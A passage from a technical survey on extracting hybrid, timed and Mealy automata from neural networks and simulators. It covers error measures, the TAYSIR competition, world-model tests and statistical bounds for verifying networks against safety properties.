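6. Infer the jump, by linear regression from the last sample before the switch to the first one after it. The user can specify that a variable such as temperature never jumps.

The program groups segments by the shape of their curves, not by what can happen afterwards, so its modes are not states in the Myhill–Nerode sense. For example, with the braking controller that works only once, the car coasts in the same way before and after its first emergency. Both stretches are likely to end up in one mode, although the network will still brake only in the first. A guard on the current variables then cannot predict when the car brakes. Gurung and colleagues assume that every mode has its own equation, but one of their benchmarks, an oscillator, has four modes and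 only two different equations. The automaton learned from it has two modes.

The opposite error is also possible because DTW compares the values themselves. Warming from 15 to 18 degrees and warming from 18 to 21 may become separate modes even if both follow the same equation.

One way to add the missing memory is to apply state merging to the sequence of modes. Similarly, MELA, the method in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026), abstracts time series into traces over a finite alphabet and learns a state machine from them with RPNI.

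POSEHAD, an earlier method by Saberi and colleagues, also uses DTW but processes each trace only once. It compares each new segment with the existing modes and either adds it to the most similar one or creates a new mode. This suits a simulator that keeps producing data, although the modes can depend on the order in which traces arrive.

Yang, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems*, divide the state space into a fixed grid and treat each cell as a mode instead of searching for modes. They train a small neural network for each cell, and the automaton changes mode when a network's prediction falls in another cell. This is meant to reduce the computation needed for verification, since only one small network is active at a time. An analyst learns little about the system from these modes, and dividing each of six variables into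 ten intervals would already give up to a million cells.

### Errors on five benchmarks

Gurung and colleagues tested their method on five simulation models, using 64 random trajectories of each for learning and 32 for testing. The table gives the average DTW distance between the outputs of the original and the learned model, for the first output variable and with the user's information about jumps:

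| System | Samples per trajectory | Gurung and colleagues | POSEHAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 13,000 | 1.8 | 9,566 |
| Two water tanks | 9,300 | 0.2 | 8,100 |
| Oscillator | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| Excitable cell | 50,000 | 58.1 | 3.1 billion |
| Engine | 1,000 | 42,000 | 13 trillion |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the distances for Gurung and colleagues' method are sums over whole trajectories, while those for POSEHAD come from separate segments. For the ball, a distance of 1.8 is an average error of about 0.0001 per sample. For the engine, 42,000 corresponds to 21 to 42 revolutions per minute, but that automaton had up to 37 modes and 137 transitions, which makes it too large to be of much use for inspection. The water-tank model lacks one of the system's four modes because no training trajectory visited it.

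The comparison probably makes POSEHAD look worse than it is. Gurung and colleagues switched off its rescaling of the data, and its guards can depend only on inputs and time, so it cannot model the bouncing ball. DTW is also a lenient measure for a model meant to get the timing right, because it stretches time before comparing. A model that switches slightly too late can still have a small error.

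### How precisely a trace locates a guard

The learned guard for the ball is equivalent to a bounce at a height of about 0.02 instead of 0. The ball is moving at a speed of 20.55 at that point and the samples are 0.001 time units apart, so the error is about the distance the ball falls between two samples, 0.0206.

A thermostat shows what this means for a safety property. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.2 degrees per second while the heating is on, and the log contains a value every 0.5 seconds, so the temperature rises by 0.1 degrees between entries. At one entry it is 20.96 degrees and the heating is on. By the next entry, the heating is off. If it had stayed on, the temperature would have reached 21.06 degrees, so the guard could be anywhere between 20.96 and 21.06.

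Suppose that the thermostat should switch off at 21 degrees and that the temperature must never exceed 21.05. A learner that places the guard at the midpoint of the interval gets 21.01, and a model checker finds no violation. But the real guard could be 21.055, in which case the temperature would exceed 21.05 between two log entries. The midpoint can be off by as much as 0.05 degrees, so passing the check provides no assurance when the margin is also 0.05.

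More switches help if they occur at different points between log entries. With n switches at random points, the remaining interval is 0.2/(n + 1) degrees wide on average, so 19 switches narrow it to 0.01. If every run starts at the same temperature, however, the runs may all give the same interval. Extending the warming and cooling lines until they meet also gives the switching temperature. If the next log entry is 20.97 and the room cools by 0.1 degrees per second, the heating must have switched off at 21.00. This method requires accurate slopes and an abrupt switch.

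If the thermostat is a neural network, it's easier to query it directly. For each query, the program restores the hidden state from just before the switch and feeds in the midpoint of the remaining temperature interval, which halves the interval. Seven queries narrow an interval of 0.1 degrees to less than 0.001, provided the network switches only once in that range. After a different history, and so with a different hidden state, the network may switch at another temperature.

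### When the network blurs the switch

A neural simulator may not reproduce abrupt switches. *CHyLL* (2025) notes that sudden jumps are hard for continuous neural networks to learn. Suppose a simulator has learned the thermostat but spreads the change from warming to cooling over ten seconds, so that the slope falls evenly from 0.2 to −0.1. With samples every 0.5 seconds, the slope estimated from the five samples before any point differs from the slope estimated from the five after it by only about 1% on the scale used for segmentation. Gurung and colleagues used a threshold of 10% for the ball and the oscillator. With that threshold, the program would find no switch and treat warming and cooling as a single mode.

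With a lower threshold, the program would detect more changes but would also flag small irregularities in the network's output. Even if the program finds the switch, an automaton with a sharp guard may describe the physical thermostat better than it describes the network. In a study of the network, the mismatch between the automaton and the network counts as an error of the automaton.

It is hard to say how serious this problem is in practice, because nobody seems to have published a timed or hybrid automaton learned from the traces of a neural simulator or controller. The experiments described here used simulation models, known automata or conventional control systems, though Bruyère and colleagues mention AI systems as a possible application.

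Some recent methods avoid explicit segmentation. CHyLL learns how the system evolves directly from time series, without identifying guards or jumps, so it produces another neural model rather than a readable automaton. *Hybrid-time PINNs* (2026) may be more useful for interpretation. The user supplies the modes and the formulas for the equations, guards and jumps, and training fits the unknown parameters without measured jump times. For the thermostat, it could estimate the guard temperature if the user already knew there were two modes.

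### What a model checker can still decide

A model checker can always determine whether a timed automaton can reach a bad location, because there are only finitely many cases to check. Clock values that lie between the same whole numbers, with their fractional parts in the same order, lead to the same behaviour and count as one case. The heater, with three locations and a ten-second limit, has at most 132 cases.

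Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every automaton whether it ever reaches a given unsafe state. Even an automaton that matched the network perfectly would therefore not guarantee an answer about safety. Some tools restrict the problem. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025), for example, covers only bounded runs of automata with a simple class of equations. Other tools compute a set that contains all reachable states and possibly more. If this set contains no unsafe state, the automaton is safe, but an unsafe state in the set may be a false alarm.

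Such a proof still depends on the learned guards and equations. In *Conservative Hybrid Automata from Development Artifacts*, Metzger, Schmitt and Schwenger (2022) point out that learned models usually allow some behaviour that the system lacks and miss some that it has. Under certain assumptions, the automaton they construct provably includes all of the system's behaviour. They build it from test traces and a runtime monitor's specification, which already divides the system's operation into phases such as take-off and landing. For an automaton with 14 modes, about 35 random traces were enough on average.

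The proof requires the specification to define phase changes exactly as the system does. This is plausible for an aircraft whose engineers wrote both, but a neural controller learns its own switching conditions, which nobody can simply look up. A more modest precaution is to let the model switch anywhere in the interval the data allow. For the thermostat, the model checker would then report a possible violation at 21.06 degrees, and the program could test the network at temperatures between 21.05 and 21.06.

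## Measuring the match and stating what remains unverified

When learning ends, someone has to judge how well the automaton matches the network. A single "fidelity" score is hard to interpret because researchers calculate it in different ways. Slimi and colleagues define it as the sum of the differences between the outputs of the network R and the automaton A,

Fidelity = Σᵢ |R(xᵢ) − A(xᵢ)|,

which would be 0 for a perfect match. Yet the scores they report for the Tomita languages are all 100, so they presumably give the percentage of sequences that match. A score is only useful together with its formula and a description of the test sequences.

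### Agreement on held-out sequences

The most common measure is the share of new sequences on which the automaton and the network give the same outputs:

agreement = (number of matching sequences) / (number of sequences tested).

If the sequences are independent draws from a distribution D, this estimates 1 − e, where e is the probability that the two differ on a sequence from D.

A high agreement rate can be almost meaningless if one output is rare. If one test sequence in 1,000 is a valid email address, an automaton that rejects everything agrees with a good network 99.9% of the time. It therefore helps to report agreement separately for the sequences the network accepts and those it rejects.

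A test set can also leave out the sequences on which errors occur. Da Silva and Yovine compared the grammars from their two methods on random well-matched bracket sequences, and the grammars agreed on all of them. The comparison included none of the 9,535 badly matched sequences that their transformer also accepted.

Agreement per step is usually much higher than agreement on whole sequences. If the outputs match with probability 0.99 at each step and errors are independent, a run of 100 steps matches completely with probability

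0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In practice errors tend to cluster, because an automaton in the wrong state often gives several wrong outputs in a row. Suppose each sequence has 100 steps and the automaton is right on 99% of all steps. Then 99% of the sequences match if all the errors fall in the other 1%, but none match if every sequence contains one error. For a safety property, one should therefore count matching sequences rather than matching steps.

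### Agreement by length

An overall average also depends on how the tester chooses lengths. Of all binary sequences with up to 20 symbols, about half have length 20 and only 0.1% have ten symbols or fewer. If the tester instead picks each length from 1 to 20 equally often, half the tests have ten symbols or fewer. The same automaton can get very different scores in the two cases. It is clearer to give the agreement for each length L:

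agreement(L) = (matching sequences of length L) / (tested sequences of length L).

This still provides no information about sequences longer than any in the test. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games of at most 150 moves. Many of the networks suddenly became extremely unreliable when games went beyond that length. They compared the networks with the rules of chess, not with learned automata, but testing an automaton only on shorter games would miss the same change.

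### Errors in probabilities

For a network with random outputs, one can compare the predicted distributions. If the network gives output o the probability p(o) after some history, and the automaton gives it q(o), their total variation distance is

½ · Σₒ |p(o) − q(o)|.

The tester averages this over many histories. Another common measure is the mean squared error, the average of (p(o) − q(o))².

Both measures give little weight to rare outcomes. Suppose the network assigns a crash a probability of 0.001 at every step and the automaton assigns it zero. The total variation distance is 0.001, and the squared error for the crash is 0.000001. But over 1,000 steps, 63% of the network's runs end in a crash and none of the automaton's do. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₒ p(o) · ln(p(o)/q(o)), is infinite here, so a tester who can read the network's probabilities can use it to detect the missing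 crash.

If the automaton is meant for model checking, one can compare the results directly:

| Pᵐᵃˣ(φ in the automaton) − Pᵐᵃˣ(φ in the network) |,

where φ is an event such as a crash. This works for benchmark systems with a known model. For a neural simulator, the second term is unknown. The tester can still run the strategy that the model checker found and compare the observed frequency with the prediction, as Shijubo and colleagues do.

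Errors can cancel out in such a comparison. Suppose a simulated car reaches an icy road in 10% of runs and crashes in 20% of those, while the automaton reaches it in 20% of runs and crashes in 10% of those. Both give a crash probability of 2%. But for a controller that always takes the icy road, the automaton predicts a crash probability of 10%, while the simulator gives 20%.

### Testing whether the states are right

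A model can predict the next output well and still have the wrong states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random contains no information about the board. But with 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only if the column is full.

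Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. They assume that the correct automaton W is known and test whether a network N has learned it. L_W(q) is the set of continuations that are valid from state q. L_N(s) is the set that the network allows after history s, meaning that it gives each symbol a probability above a threshold such as 0.01. For two states q₁ and q₂, the boundary B_W contains the shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂. B_N is the corresponding set for the network after two histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to these states. The two measures are:

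- recall = |B_W ∩ (L_N(s₁) \ L_N(s₂))| / |B_W|
- precision = |B_N ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_N|

The distinction test uses pairs of different states, and recall is low if the network treats them alike. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. No continuation should separate them, so precision is 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns that the transformers predicted were legal, but the other scores were much lower:

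| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with random variation | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The transformer trained on random walks nearly always distinguished different situations. But in half the cases where two routes led to the same place and had the same destination, it allowed different continuations. An exact automaton for this network would therefore need more states than one for the real street map.

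The scores depend on the probability threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity criticise as arbitrary. The two researchers instead consider only the network's most likely move and search for legal games in which that move is illegal.

The same idea can test a learned automaton, with the automaton in the role of W. For a deterministic network, the tester can calculate two scores:

- The merge score uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state of the automaton. It is the share of random continuations on which the network gives the same outputs after both.
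- The split score uses pairs that lead to different states. It is the share for which the network's outputs differ on the suffix that separates the two states.

These scores help to locate errors. In the three-state hypothesis for the braking network that works only once, the empty history and nnnc lead to the same state, although the network will never brake again after nnnc. Continuations of one or two inputs don't reveal this error, because the output is "off" in both cases, but the continuation nnn does. No fixed continuation length is always enough, and the choice of histories matters too. The heater network that misses its alarm on the 41st consecutive h would almost certainly get a perfect merge score, because random histories hardly ever contain 40 h in a row.

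### What the TAYSIR competition rewarded

In spring 2023, the TAYSIR competition asked participants to extract simple models from trained networks. The competition included 11 networks that accept or reject sequences and ten that assign them probabilities (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). They included recurrent networks and transformers, trained on artificial languages, protein sequences, natural language and software data. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted a model.

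A lower score was better:

score = ½ · C · error + ¼ · (model's memory / network's memory) + ¼ · (model's time / network's time).

For the first group of networks, the error was the share of misclassified sequences and C was 1. For the second, it was the mean squared error, and C scaled it up because the raw values were tiny. The organisers measured errors against the network's outputs, not the correct answers. This is the right way to measure fidelity, but a low error doesn't imply a good classifier. In task 9 of the first group, the network classified only 64% of its own test data correctly, while the best automaton's output differed from the network's on 0.7% of sequences.

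Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) won overall and describe their method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They used L* and KV and searched for counterexamples with tests based on the current hypothesis. For networks that assign probabilities, a mapper sorted the outputs into 10 to 200 intervals, and the automaton returned the mean of the interval it predicted. They had the best score on nine of the ten tasks in this group.

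In the first group, they had the lowest error, or shared it, on ten of the 11 tasks but the best score on only four, because the score also depended on memory use. In task 2, their automaton made no errors on the test set but lost to a model that made one error per 100,000 sequences and used 89 megabytes instead of 120. The automaton itself took up very little of this memory. As Muškardin and colleagues note, a DFA with 1,000 states and ten input symbols takes up 37 kilobytes, whereas the organisers' software used about 120 megabytes even for a model that always gave the same answer. This overhead varied with the versions of the software libraries, so the ranking partly reflected who had found the smallest versions, a problem that Eyraud and colleagues acknowledge.

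The score also did not measure whether a person could read the model, and the winning DFA for task 1 had 7,708 states. This DFA agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation sequences given to participants, but it was wrong on 7.5% of the hidden test sequences. The winners' report gives this error rate as 0.075%, apparently mistaking a fraction for a percentage. The validation sequences had been used as tests during learning, so agreement on them was not independent evidence of accuracy. The hidden sequences may also have been harder.

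For task 2, Muškardin and colleagues extracted an eight-state automaton that made no errors on the hidden test set. A stronger search then produced a ten-state automaton, so the network must differ from the eight-state one on some sequences outside the test set.

### From the automaton's violations to the network's

Suppose a model checker has examined an automaton for violations of a safety property. Let v be the probability that the automaton violates the property on an input sequence from D, and let e again be the probability that the automaton and the network give different outputs. Whenever the network violates the property, either the automaton gives the same outputs and violates it too, or the two differ. Therefore

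P(network violates the property) ≤ v + e.

Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, applied the case v = 0 to conventional programs. They learned an automaton of the paths a program can take. If the automaton contained no path to an error, they concluded that the program was free of errors, up to the automaton's error rate and confidence level.

If the automaton has no violations and e = 0.01, the network may still violate the property in up to 100 of 10,000 episodes on average. The model checker's proof doesn't reduce this number, because it covers every input sequence only for the automaton. The bound also requires e to be measured over whole episodes. If the outputs match on 99% of steps and errors are independent, e is about 0.63 for episodes of 100 steps, which allows about 6,300 violations.

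If the network's outputs are random, the total variation distance between the network's and the automaton's distributions over whole traces replaces e. For runs of T steps, this distance is at most T · d, where d is the average distance per step along the network's own runs. With d = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

### Bounding the error with fresh tests

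To find an upper limit for e, the tester draws n new sequences from D and compares the outputs of the finished automaton with those of the network. If the true error is e, the probability of seeing no mismatch is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

So 300 matching sequences give a limit of about 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. With one mismatch the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

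*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to tests for harmful outputs. If none of 520 prompts leads to a harmful output, the limit on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%. The paper also shows that if the true rate is one in 1,000, a test of 313 prompts will miss the fault 73% of the time.

The rule assumes independent draws and a sample size fixed in advance. The learner's own queries don't count toward this sample because the algorithm chose them, so da Silva and Yovine call for a separate sampler with a fixed distribution. The rule also fails if the tester keeps adding sequences until the result looks good. A method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) avoids this problem. It gives an upper limit on the probability of a failure that testing has not yet revealed. The limit stays valid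 throughout testing, so the tester can stop as soon as it is low enough.

For a single property, the automaton doesn't improve the bound. If it has no violations and matches the network on n fresh runs, the network has no violations on those runs either, so the tester could have obtained the limit of 3/n by checking the network's outputs directly. The automaton is useful when there are many properties, because one value of e covers every property of the outputs, including any thought of later. Testing 20 properties directly, with 95% confidence in all 20 limits at once, would raise each limit to about 6/n.

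### When the inputs change

The limit on e applies only to D. If a new policy produces a distribution D′ in which no sequence is more than c times as likely as under D, the error under D′ is at most c · e. The factor c can grow quickly with the number of steps. If the new policy doubles the probability of one action at each of ten steps, c can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With e = 0.01, the bound is then 10.24, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

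If an adversary always sends the sequence that triggers the fault, the three-state machine's error on the heater network with a single fault after 12 inputs rises from 0.024% to 100%.

The effect also appears in experiments. Muškardin used PAC sampling, with a tolerated error of 0.1%, to learn an automaton from a network trained on balanced parentheses. Random-W testing, which draws from a different distribution, refuted this automaton after 15 tests, and the transition-focus search refuted it after one. Muškardin warns that a PAC guarantee can create a "false sense of security" if the sampling distribution doesn't match actual use.

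Similar changes occur when researchers compare networks with known rules. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on ten million random chess games. It made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the network's own preferred moves, corrected if illegal, and in 97% against an adversary that chose legal moves to provoke illegal replies. Another network, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move against this adversary in just under 40% of games after familiar openings and in 86% after 60 random opening moves.

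Even small changes can make a model fail more often. Vafa and colleagues had transformers plan taxi routes but sometimes replaced a turn with another legal one. Without such detours, 99% of the routes from the transformer trained on shortest paths were valid. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, 69% were valid, and with a 10% chance, only 8% were.

Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) state such a guarantee well in *Bridging the Gap*, although their system contains no neural network. They learned models of Sancus, a security architecture for small processors, to check whether an attacker could discover secret data. They specify the attacker's possible actions, the sampling distribution, a tolerated error and failure probability of 1% each, and the assumption that the system behaves like a Mealy machine. Because the check compares four learned models, they put the combined guarantee at 0.99⁴,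 or about 96%.

However, their sampler chooses actions at random, whereas a real attacker would look for a sequence that works, so the 96% is not the probability that Sancus is secure. The attacks they found are stronger evidence, since anyone can replay them.

### What each method allows one to claim

The following table lists the strongest claim that each method supports if its assumptions hold:

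| Method | What one can claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| L* queries alone | The automaton reproduces all recorded answers, and its states reflect real differences in the network | All sequences that the learner didn't run |
| Random tests without a mismatch | An upper limit on the error under D, at a stated confidence | Rare faults, longer sequences and other distributions |
| Complete test suite for k extra states | Exact agreement on sequences of any length, if the network has at most k states more than the automaton | Faults that need more extra states |
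| Search based on hidden vectors | Every counterexample found is real | Similar vectors that lead to different behaviour later |
| Merging states in recorded traces | Probability estimates for situations and actions that are common in the data | Rare outcomes, actions that the policy avoids, and wrongly merged states |
| Learning clocks or differential equations | Approximate timing and dynamics in the recorded modes | Exact switching points and modes that no trace visited |
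| Black-box checking with a replayed violation | The network violates the property on this input | How often this happens in use |
| Black-box checking without a violation | The final automaton satisfies the property | Violations that the search for counterexamples missed |

Two gaps affect every row. The first arises if, for example, a mapper represents all distances below 10 metres by a reading of 5 metres, because the tests then never show how the network reacts to 9.9 metres. The tester can narrow this gap by varying the readings in the fresh tests. The limit on e then includes errors within a symbol, weighted by how often each reading occurs.

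The results also apply only to the exact weights the tester used. Fine-tuning or compressing the network creates a new system, and even different hardware can change outputs close to a decision boundary. The learner doesn't always have to learn a new automaton from scratch. The tester can compare the old automaton with the new network on 300 fresh sequences, and any mismatch gives the learner a counterexample to start from.

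### An example of a complete statement

Suppose engineers have retrained the braking network and learned a new automaton from it. They could report the result like this:

> We tested the braking network identified by the attached checksum on the listed hardware, resetting it before every sequence. Its inputs are n, for distances from 0 to 10 metres, and c, for distances above 10 and up to 50 metres. Its outputs are "brake" and "off". L* with random-W tests returned a Mealy machine with three states, whose outputs all matched the network's on 3,000 new simulated drives of 100 readings each, with the network controlling the car. With 95% confidence, the two differ on at most 0.1% of such drives. The safety rule requires the car to brake from the fourth consecutive n on. The automaton starts braking on the third, and a model checker proved that it always obeys the rule. The network therefore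 breaks the rule on at most 0.1% of such drives, with the same confidence. The network also passed all 128 tests of a suite that is complete for five extra states, using fixed readings of 5 and 20 metres. If it has at most eight states for these two readings, it agrees with the automaton on every sequence of them. We have not verified the network on longer drives, in other traffic, or on readings chosen to make it fail. Rare faults may remain, including faults that need more than five extra states. The results do not cover distances above 50 metres, changed weights or other hardware, and we have not compared the simulator with a real car.
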